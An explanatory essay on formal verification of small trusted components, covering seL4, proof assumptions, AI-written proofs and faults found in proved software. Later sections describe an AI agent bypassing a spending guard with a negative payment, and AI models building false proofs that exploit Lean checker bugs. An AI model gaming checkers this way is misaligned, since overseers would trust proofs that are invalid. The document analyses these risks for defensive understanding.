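For decades, engineers largely assumed, without measuring it, that a small core made a system more secure. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tried to measure the benefit. They compared Linux, whose kernel then had about 26 million lines, with a microkernel design, in which the kernel does only the most basic work and services such as the file system run as separate programs. They modelled the design on seL4, a microkernel of about 9,000 lines with a machine-checked proof. At an optimistic rate of half a fault per thousand lines, they estimated that Linux would have about 13,000 faults. At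 the same rate, an unproved kernel of seL4's size would have four or five.

They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public database rated critical as of late 2017. For each one they asked what an attacker could do if the same service ran on a microkernel. They imagined a faultless application that needs a network connection, storage and a display, and assumed the worst about each attack. Two of them scored every vulnerability independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had too little information to score, which left 112:

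| Effect of the change in design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to the application on any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| Harmless only if the microkernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can stop a service but not read or alter data | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 faults was in a driver for wireless accessories. In Linux, a malformed packet could crash the kernel or possibly let an attacker run code with full privileges. On a microkernel, the driver would be a separate program with access to little besides the Wi-Fi service, so the same fault could do much less damage. Most of the benefit in the table comes from this sort of isolation.

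Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical. That figure includes 43 that would still let an attacker read or alter data, so the 40% in the first two rows is a better measure of how many problems would disappear. The scores also involve judgment. They argue in the text that one file-system flaw would only interrupt service to an application that encrypts its files, but in their full table they list it as a threat to the data too.

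The comparison is also hypothetical. The microkernel system the authors imagined, which would do everything Linux does, did not exist, and its services would have had their own faults, which no database could list. The authors also had a stake in the answer, because they worked at the institutions that developed seL4, and Heiser had co-written the papers on its proof. In a blog post about the study, microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), Heiser called the design of Linux, Windows and macOS "fundamentally and irreparably broken". This doesn't make the scores wrong, and the vulnerability-by-vulnerability list lets others check them, but scorers without a stake might have been less generous in borderline cases.

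Speed is less of an objection now than it was for KSOS. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimated the overhead for a demanding workload of 61,000 requests to the operating system per second. He assumed that each request needs two extra round trips between programs, and that each round trip takes 1,000 processor cycles. That makes 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of one 3 GHz processor core. He considers this estimate conservative, but he did not measure the overhead.

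Small size has not kept microkernels free of serious faults. In *seL4*, Heiser acknowledges that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial operating systems built on microkernels. He sees a microkernel's small size mainly as an opportunity to prove the code correct.

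## What a machine-checked proof of a small component covers

In 2009 Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and their colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel does only what its specification allows. The earlier formal work on Scomp had covered only a top-level specification, not the code.

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which programmers write as individual processor instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was about 200,000 lines long, enough to fill 3,500 printed pages according to *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

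### Refinement

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification states what each kernel operation does, but not how.
2. The executable specification is a detailed design that fixes the data structures and algorithms. The team derived it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
3. The C code is the fast version, which a compiler translates for the processor.

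A detailed description refines a more abstract one if it does only what the abstract one allows. It may do less, because it fixes choices that the abstract one leaves open. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any program that is ready or leave the processor idle. The detailed design requires the scheduler to search from the highest priority to the lowest and let programs of equal priority take turns. The C code implements this rule with linked lists and packed bits.

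To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R that matches states of the detailed system with states of the abstract one. For every kind of step, they then showed that

if R(s, σ) and s → s′, then some σ′ exists with σ → σ′ and R(s′, σ′)

Here s is a state of the detailed system and σ is the matching abstract state. Whenever the detailed system moves from s to s′, the abstract system has an allowed move from σ to a state that matches s′. The same argument then applies to the next move, so a finite proof covers runs of any length. The team proved that the design refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the design, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

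The steps include those of ordinary programs running on the kernel. The model lets such a program change any memory it can reach in any way, so the theorem holds for buggy and malicious programs too. Moon and Varshney later treated the AI in their proof in much the same way.

If the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, make it run foreign code or make it write past the end of an array. Every call to the kernel finishes, the kernel never runs out of memory, and its arithmetic never overflows or divides by zero. A bad driver or application can still freeze other parts of the system, but Heiser and colleagues say a supervising program can stay in control of a correctly configured system.

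The team later extended the proof down to the compiled machine code (the binary) and up to security properties. Automatic tools check that the binary implements the C code. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* describes theorems that the specification enforces integrity (programs can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (programs can't read data without permission).

### What the proof assumes

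seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that the current proofs depend on. Compared with the 2009 list, only one major item has gone, and only for some versions of the kernel:

| Assumption | What could go wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | They mistranslate correct C code | Removed where the binary proof applies and the builder uses the right compiler settings |
| Assembly code | An error in the instructions that enter and leave the kernel | Remains, for about 340 lines on Arm processors |
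| Boot code | About 1,200 lines start the kernel in a bad state | Remains, though the team proved an earlier version down to a detailed design |
| Hardware | The processor is faulty, or someone has tampered with it | Remains |
| Cache management | The processor uses an outdated copy of data or of an address table | Remains |
| Direct memory access | A device such as a network card overwrites the kernel without going through the processor | Remains, so drivers for such devices need their own proofs |

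The proof is also weaker for virtual memory, through which the processor translates the addresses that programs use. People had to work out which conditions to prove, and the proof checker can't detect any they missed. The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing channels.

The seL4 project has proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, but not every theorem has been proved for every version. The project names the multicore kernel and the Intel virtualization extensions as examples of unproved configurations in which people have found defects. A customer who needs the binary proof therefore has to check that it covers their exact processor and build options.

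The security theorems also depend on the system's configuration. Integrity fails, for example, if the person configuring two supposedly isolated programs gives one write access to the other. For some configurations, the project has a verified start-up program that sets permissions from a written description, but an engineer still has to write that description correctly.

### A valid proof of an incomplete specification

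Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend up to $100 and puts a three-line guard in front of the payment service:

```
def approve(total, amount):
    if total + amount > 100: return total, False
    return total + amount, True
```

The guard receives the total so far and the amount the agent wants to pay. It returns the new total and its decision. The specification is that if the recorded total is at most 100 before a request, it is at most 100 afterwards.

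The proof has two cases. If the new total would exceed 100, the guard returns the old total, which was at most 100. Otherwise it returns the new total, which is at most 100. This is a complete proof for all whole numbers, and a proof checker would accept it.

Now the agent asks to pay −$1,000. The guard approves, because −1,000 is less than 100, and records a total of −1,000. The payment service rejects the negative payment, so no money moves, but the agent can now spend $1,100.

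The specification limits the recorded total but not the money that leaves the account. If the engineer had specified a limit on that money too, the proof would have required that payments never exceed the recorded total. The negative request makes payments exceed that total, so the proof would have failed and led the engineer to the missing check. A guard that refuses every payment would also satisfy the original specification.

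seL4's abstract specification has a similar gap. A kernel that always left the processor idle would satisfy the scheduling rule above. The real kernel does not do this, because its C code also refines the detailed design, which has the priority rule. But an engineer who relies on the abstract specification alone can't conclude that a shutdown handler will ever get a turn on the processor.

Trustworthy Systems warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The seL4 project still tests code it has proved, partly to check whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

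### Why proved components stayed small

During the first refinement, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed design, roughly half of them to fix bugs. They also found 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and early use had caught only 16. The other 144 were about 19 per thousand verified lines, similar to the rate Basili and Perricone found in short Fortran modules. Most were typing errors, misreadings or forgotten updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

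Sources give different figures for the cost because they count different work:

| Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Specification, prototype and C code, including design and testing |
| 11 | Proof work specific to seL4 |
| 20 | All proof work, including 9 person-years on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse |
| 25 | The whole project, according to Trustworthy Systems |

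The first and third rows add up to 22.5, so the last figure was probably rounded up or includes some extra work. Heiser and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would take 8 person-years the second time, 6 of them on the proof. The total was twice their estimate for building such a kernel by ordinary methods, without a proof.

Other projects also needed far more proof than code. The machine-checked proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). For seL4, the ratio of proof to code was about 27 to 1, counting the libraries.

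Much of this work concerns invariants, facts that must stay true throughout a run, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. Proving them took 80% of the effort in the first refinement. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a kernel with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants has four times as many combinations to check. Many of these are trivial, but the proof effort can still grow faster than the code.

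The team added a kernel call that combined existing ones, which took a day to build and less than a person-week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and redoing the proof took about a person-year.

Small size was necessary for the seL4 proof, but it did not make the kernel simple. Heiser and colleagues note that cutting a kernel to the minimum leaves parts that depend heavily on one another. They made the proof manageable partly by supporting only one processor core and turning off interrupts during most kernel work. They also moved decisions about memory allocation into ordinary programs. This shortened the kernel, but the allocation code remained in the trusted computing base and still needed separate verification.

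### Proofs written by AI

In October 2026, the size limit on machine-checked proofs rose considerably. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic restated what these tests check for as properties of the compiled programs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked them.

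EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, each compiled as a single-threaded program for a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux in place of the real system. The proofs show that, for any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code). They don't cover library functions that the entry points never use, or the different machine code that a compiler produces for an Intel or Arm processor.

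Within those bounds, the proof guarantees far more than testing could. A 64 MB file has 512 million bits, so it has 2 to the power of 512 million possible values. Where Claude found and patched bugs, the proof applies to the patched code, not to the copies already in use. Anthropic also published specifications for some targets that Claude could not prove.

The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof according to Smith (2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or a billion according to Keles (2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Lines in different proof languages aren't equivalent, and a machine may write wordy proofs, but length is clearly no longer the obstacle it was. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a 13-million-line proof that Claude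 had written in 11 days.

But the theorems about the libraries are much weaker than seL4's. A library could return the wrong answer every time and still pass, as long as it never crashed. The three-line payment guard would pass too. Its fault is a logic bug, which means the software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

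AI systems have also proved richer properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied a Google DeepMind system to the main software library for Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. A person guided one AI agent in writing the specification, and other agents wrote the proofs. The properties they proved include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.

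Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a news report that the project took four weeks. According to the same report, the researchers checked the method on old versions of Signal with known flaws, and it identified the flaws and the proofs failed. The result covers a program built for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

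### What has to stay simple now

Now that proofs take less work, there is less reason to keep a guard small just so that it can be verified. The libraries in the Anthropic project were ordinary software, whereas the seL4 team had designed its kernel to make the proof easier. A guard can now contain more complicated code, such as a parser for a messy file format, and still have a machine-checked proof.

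As Kleppmann argued, nobody needs to read the proof if a sound checker accepts it. Heiser and colleagues thought a programmer could write an independent checker for the seL4 proof in a few hundred lines, and the same checker can check a proof of any length.

People have to read the specification, and it can be long. seL4's abstract specification had 4,900 lines, more than half as many as its C code. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. That is three times as long as seL4's C code, and a mistake in it could make the theorem worthless even though the proof still passes. Other projects should be able to reuse the processor description, but each new guard needs its own specification.

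*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that work remaining valuable, but the Signal figures support their conclusion. Keles is optimistic about formal verification, but being told that a system is "formally verified" doesn't make him confident in it, because people mean many different things by the phrase.

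The model used in a proof must also match the program that runs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into a proof language. The agents proved theorems about the copy and compared it with the original on tens of thousands of inputs per function. This produced 418 bug reports, but the match between the copy and the original was tested, not proved, so a theorem might not hold for real Python if the tests missed a difference.

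Proofs about compiled code avoid that gap and remove the compiler from the trusted computing base. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a reason for working on binaries and presents a proof that covers a complete Linux process on an x86 processor. The proof still depends on accurate models of the processor and Linux.

For the 40-line shutdown handler, such a model could be the largest thing anyone has to trust. The handler's specification takes two sentences in English, but a formal version has to define files, process numbers, time and what it means for the operating system to end a process. Those definitions would probably be longer than the handler. An engineer might learn more by reading the 40 lines and rehearsing a shutdown, and save the proof for a guard whose code is much longer than its formal specification.

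## Faults found in proved software

Several groups have tested or attacked software that had a machine-checked proof. Their results give some idea of which faults a proof removes and which remain.

### Random programs for compilers

A compiler has a wrong-code error if it accepts a valid program and, without warning, produces machine code that does something other than what the program specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) looked for such errors with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so nobody had to work out the right output beforehand. Csmith's programs had to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, because compilers may treat those differently.

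In three years, Csmith found more than 325 new bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The 11 included CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning.

CompCert had six wrong-code errors, all in its front end, which the proof did not cover. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled code evaluated it as false because CompCert got the rules for negative numbers wrong. Partly because of reports of these errors, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

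Two other bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The description omitted this limit, so the proof was valid for a processor slightly different from the real one. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction.

Csmith found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's middle end, the proved part that optimizes programs, although it found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers. After about six processor-years of testing, CompCert's development version of early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find any wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence for the proof, but only for the parts of C that Csmith used, which did not include floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion.

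In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) reviewed the bugs found since then. They found no problems in the proved parts. Most bugs were in the last step, where unproved code expands some instructions and prints the result.

Framatome uses CompCert to compile the software for its nuclear reactor protection systems. This software makes many memory copies, which CompCert expands in its unproved last step. To speed up the copies, Berard and Kreckel wrote a new proved step that expands them earlier, instead of adding optimizations to the unproved step (*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, 2026). This also made the trusted computing base smaller.

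### Three proved distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on changes even if some servers crash or messages arrive late. These protocols are known to be hard to implement, so they are a good test of what proof can do.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, and they tested the servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned errors from the operating system. They found 16 bugs:

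| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the thin unproved layer that joins the proved code to the operating system | 11 | A server erases its old backup before the new one is safely on disk |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A request may take effect twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

One of the shim-layer bugs was in how Verdi's servers received requests. They used TCP, a network protocol that delivers bytes in the right order but doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins. Suppose a client sends a request of 3,000 bytes, and only 1,400 have arrived when the server checks:

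1. The server asks the operating system for new data and receives the 1,400 bytes.
2. It treats them as the whole request and tries to decode them.
3. The decoding fails because the rest is missing.
4. The failure raises an error that crashes the server.

The fix is to store incoming bytes until the whole request has arrived. The proof could not reveal this bug because it covered what the server does with a request, on the assumption that the shim layer delivers requests whole. Ordinary tests could easily miss it too, since a short request usually arrives in one piece.

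The 40-line shutdown handler could have the same fault. If it reads the file while another program is still writing the agent's process number, 4127, it may read only 41 and end process 41 instead.

Five of the 11 shim-layer bugs involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved resource limits. Nine made a server crash or hang. Some also produced wrong results. For example, if a restarting Verdi server failed to open its backup file for any reason, such as a temporary memory shortage, it treated the backup as missing. It could then answer requests as if nobody had ever stored any data.

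One crash happened in code that a tool had generated from proved code. A recursive function ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function had been proved to compute the right answer, but the proof assumed there was always enough memory. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim-layer bugs, although an operator whose server crashed might reasonably blame the proved function.

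Two of the tool bugs together made IronFleet's verification meaningless. The package contained a prover built for 64-bit computers and supporting libraries built for 32-bit ones, so the prover crashed. The verifier then printed a summary with no errors, followed by a message about the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, reported success and built the program. It would have accepted any program, including one that asserted a contradiction.

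The specification bugs had not caused any wrong results, but they could have hidden future mistakes. To demonstrate one, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognized repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. If a user asked the changed program once to add 1 to a counter, it might add 2. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because they didn't understand the specified property to include protection against repeated requests.

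Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, so their failure to find any is good evidence. They also sampled 555 bug reports for four unproved systems in ordinary use and found that 12 concerned protocols. This comparison adds little, because if protocol bugs made up the same 2% of bugs in proved systems, a sample of 16 bugs would contain none about 70% of the time.

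The study attributes the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A proved component can break its specified behavior only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has another that hides it. The shim layer has no such protection, so a single mistake there can cause a failure. The specifications, shim layer and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base, yet all 16 bugs were in them or in the code's use of resources.

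### A proved compression library

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library for compressing and decompressing files, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems is that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in April in which Anthropic's Claude was asked to attack the library. Claude was given the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on learning that the code had a proof. It ran 16 fuzz-testing programs for about 19 hours and found two bugs in roughly 105 million test runs.

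One fault was in the unproved part of lean-zip that reads archive files. A 156-byte archive could list a file as several exabytes long, and lean-zip would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The usual unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the archive.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request was close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved only about 23 bytes but could write far more data than that. The fault affected every version of Lean, and so potentially any Lean program that let outsiders influence the size of an array.

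The tests found no memory errors in the proved code, but Lean's type system and runtime checks prevent most such errors even in programs without proofs. The fuzzing also checked mainly for crashes and memory faults, which would not reveal a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing. The result is therefore better evidence about the code around the proof than about the value of the proof.

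### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, a cryptographic software company, maintains the libcrux library, parts of which have proofs. On 5 February 2026 Symbolic Software, a security consultancy, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related Cryspen libraries.

Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He discussed two bugs in libcrux, both in unproved code, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also described the record of HACL\*, an older library he had worked on, which has 135,000 lines of code generated from proved sources and 1,800 lines of unproved supporting code. In nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in its specifications, but bugs turned up more often in the supporting code.

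Symbolic Software responded with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which describes three errors in the proofs for ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

The simplest error concerned rounding. To decompress a number, ML-KEM multiplies it by 3,329, divides by a power of two and rounds the result. A common way to round a division is to add half the divisor first, so when the divisor is 2, the specification should have added 1. It added 1,664, which is correct for a neighboring function that divides by 3,329. As a result, the specification decompressed 0 to 832.

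Another part of the specification left out a conversion and added numbers in two incompatible forms. In both cases, the code that users run was correct. The third error was a lemma, a small theorem used in a larger proof, which stated that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit.

A proof checker should have rejected all of this, but Cryspen had configured its build to accept the relevant modules without checking them. The default settings skipped modules that took a long time to verify, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned those checks back on. Yet Cryspen's status table listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

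Symbolic Software argues that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong specification. This doesn't hold for the two specification errors, because there the code and the specification disagree, so a serious attempt to finish the proofs would have failed and exposed them. The main problem was that people trusted proofs that no machine had checked.

Bhargavan's statement about verified code is defensible only if code with unchecked proofs doesn't count as verified, but Cryspen's table listed some of that code as verified. Bhargavan does say in his post that only some modules have proofs and that the company had begun to make its documentation more precise.

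*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) gives Symbolic Software's later count of 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi and his company were openly quarrelling with Cryspen, but anyone can check the rounding constant against the published standard. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's proved cryptographic code, though the two projects differed considerably in how they documented their proofs and how regularly they ran them.

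### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Lean's proof checker accepts a proof only if its core, called the kernel, accepts it. Mistakes elsewhere in Lean don't harm the result as long as the kernel rejects invalid proofs. This makes the kernel a guard, like the checker in Kleppmann's argument, except that Lean's official kernel is ordinary C++ code that has not been verified.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

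The disproof was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement at all follows, and reported it as bug 14576. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the failure in a postmortem quoted at length by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The two checkers had unrelated bugs:

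- **Lean's kernel** skipped a check on some nested data types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a type by building a helper type. If the original had a parameter that none of its data used, the parameter vanished from the helper type, and the kernel never checked what the proof had put there.
- **Nanoda** did check that parameter. But when an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not verify that the expression named the right type of record.

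The false proof contained an expression of the kind that nanoda mishandled, in a place that Lean's kernel did not check. Lean's front end would normally have caught the problem, but a program that runs while Lean builds a project can send definitions straight to the kernel.

Someone had reported the nanoda bug separately, and it was fixed a week before the Lean report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both checkers. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

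An honest proof would rarely trigger unrelated bugs in both checkers by accident. But a person or an AI model looking for a proof that both checkers will accept can combine the bugs on purpose, so the protection from a second checker depends on who or what writes the proofs.

Monniaux and Boulmé had relied on this distinction in 2022. They cited a finding that people had discovered about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq, which checks CompCert's proofs. They weren't very worried, because CompCert's developers had no reason to exploit such a bug deliberately and were very unlikely to do so by mistake. Their argument is still good for proofs by people who want them to be right, but it is weaker for a proof from an AI system whose training or instructions reward it for getting proofs accepted.

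More bugs followed that summer, several found with AI. Release notes from Lean (2026) for 21 August describe one that OpenAI's internal models discovered. The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons to save time, and the order of those comparisons could change later results. An OpenAI agent used this bug to build two false proofs, both of which nanoda rejected. Nanoda accepted a false proof based on another kernel bug, apparently because nanoda had the same fault. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that Lean would also accept a false proof because of a faulty text-handling function outside the kernel.

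Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which checks the seL4 proofs. Several of Lean's bugs were in features that make the kernel faster or more convenient, such as cached comparisons and nested types. A kernel without those features would be easier to check, but proofs would take longer to write or to run.

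### A reported specification error in seL4

The seL4 project reports no case since 2009 in which proved code departed from its specification. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unproved code in the kernel, including start-up code, and in assumptions about hardware and compilers.

Some people think this record is incomplete. In *The SeL4 Microkernel*, an online discussion of an introduction to seL4, the commenter ryao wrote that a specification error had once led to memory corruption. According to ryao, the specification allowed the kernel to overwrite part of a message it had just created, and the developers had to correct both the code and the proof. Another commenter agreed that the code had followed a faulty specification. A third objected that the kernel had only overwritten a value belonging to an ordinary program, which could make that program misbehave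 but would not damage the kernel.

The project's account of its proofs does not mention the incident, so the claim is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed. The omission doesn't contradict the claim, because the project counts departures from the specification, and code that follows a bad specification isn't one. If the claim is right, the kernel had a fault that could harm users and that the project could still leave out of its count.

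### Where the faults were

For four of these cases, the sources give enough detail to count the faults by location:

| Software | Unproved code and tools | Specifications, models and proofs | Proved code that broke its specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, wrong-code and processor-model bugs (Yang and colleagues) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 14 | 2 | 0 |
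| lean-zip | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cryspen's libraries (Kobeissi) | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 8 | 0 |

The zeros are less surprising than they look. If the proof checker works and somebody has run it, code that breaks its specification cannot pass, so any remaining fault has to be somewhere else. The last column is good evidence that the tools usually work, but it doesn't measure how often proved software does something its users don't want.

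The other two columns also depend on how people searched for faults. Fuzzers are good at finding crashes, which are common in code that reads files and network messages. They are much worse at finding a specification that permits the wrong behavior, because the program still runs normally. Specification errors could therefore be more common than the table suggests.

The counts also don't give fault rates, because the categories contain very different amounts of code. Highly skilled teams wrote most of this software, and none of the studies compared it with software by an equally careful team that spent the same effort on testing. Fonseca and colleagues urge caution in generalizing from three systems and 16 bugs. The studies don't report how often any of the software failed in service, so they can't give a probability of failure on demand.

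The first column matters most for a small guard. Apart from one comparison with the word STOP, the shutdown handler reads files, converts text to a number and calls the operating system. Almost all of its 40 lines are therefore the kind of code where these groups found most of the faults, and a proof that assumed those steps worked would cover very little of the handler.

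## How much a simple guard lowers the probability of failure

Suppose a main system and its guard each fail on one demand in 1,000. They will fail together on one demand in a million only if their failures are independent. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes engineers who multiplied failure rates in this way while licensing a protection system with two parallel parts. The system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a million (10⁻⁶), and the engineers reached that figure by multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻².

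The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure does not change the probability of the other's. The engineers accepted that there might be some dependence but believed their two figures were pessimistic enough to make up for it. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this sets pessimism about the figures against optimism about independence without estimating the size of either. In one of their examples, each part fails on one demand in 1,000, and an assessor is 90% sure that the failures are no worse than independent. The remaining 10% doubt raises the assessor's cautious estimate of the probability that both parts fail from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁴. After 2,000 demands without a failure, the estimate is still 2 × 10⁻⁵.

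### Programs that fail together

The best-known evidence against independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and it produced 241 yes-or-no results for each case. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random cases. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its results differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

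Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Individual pairs could be much worse. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. Multiplying their failure rates predicts 0.3 joint failures in a million cases. But the Irvine program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed, about 1,000 times as many as predicted.

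The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and its designers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the criticisms contained inaccuracies. A recent repetition is better evidence for the result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. If the programs failed independently, two or more would be expected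 to fail on the same case about 115 times in a million, but this happened 429 times.

Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they measured the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

Extra programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131. Part of this drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. When all three programs had the common mistake, they failed together 419 times.

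Dependence doesn't require anyone to copy. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each program has a one in ten chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. But on a hard demand, both fail with a chance of one in 100, so they fail together on one demand in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as multiplication predicts. In general,

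P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB)

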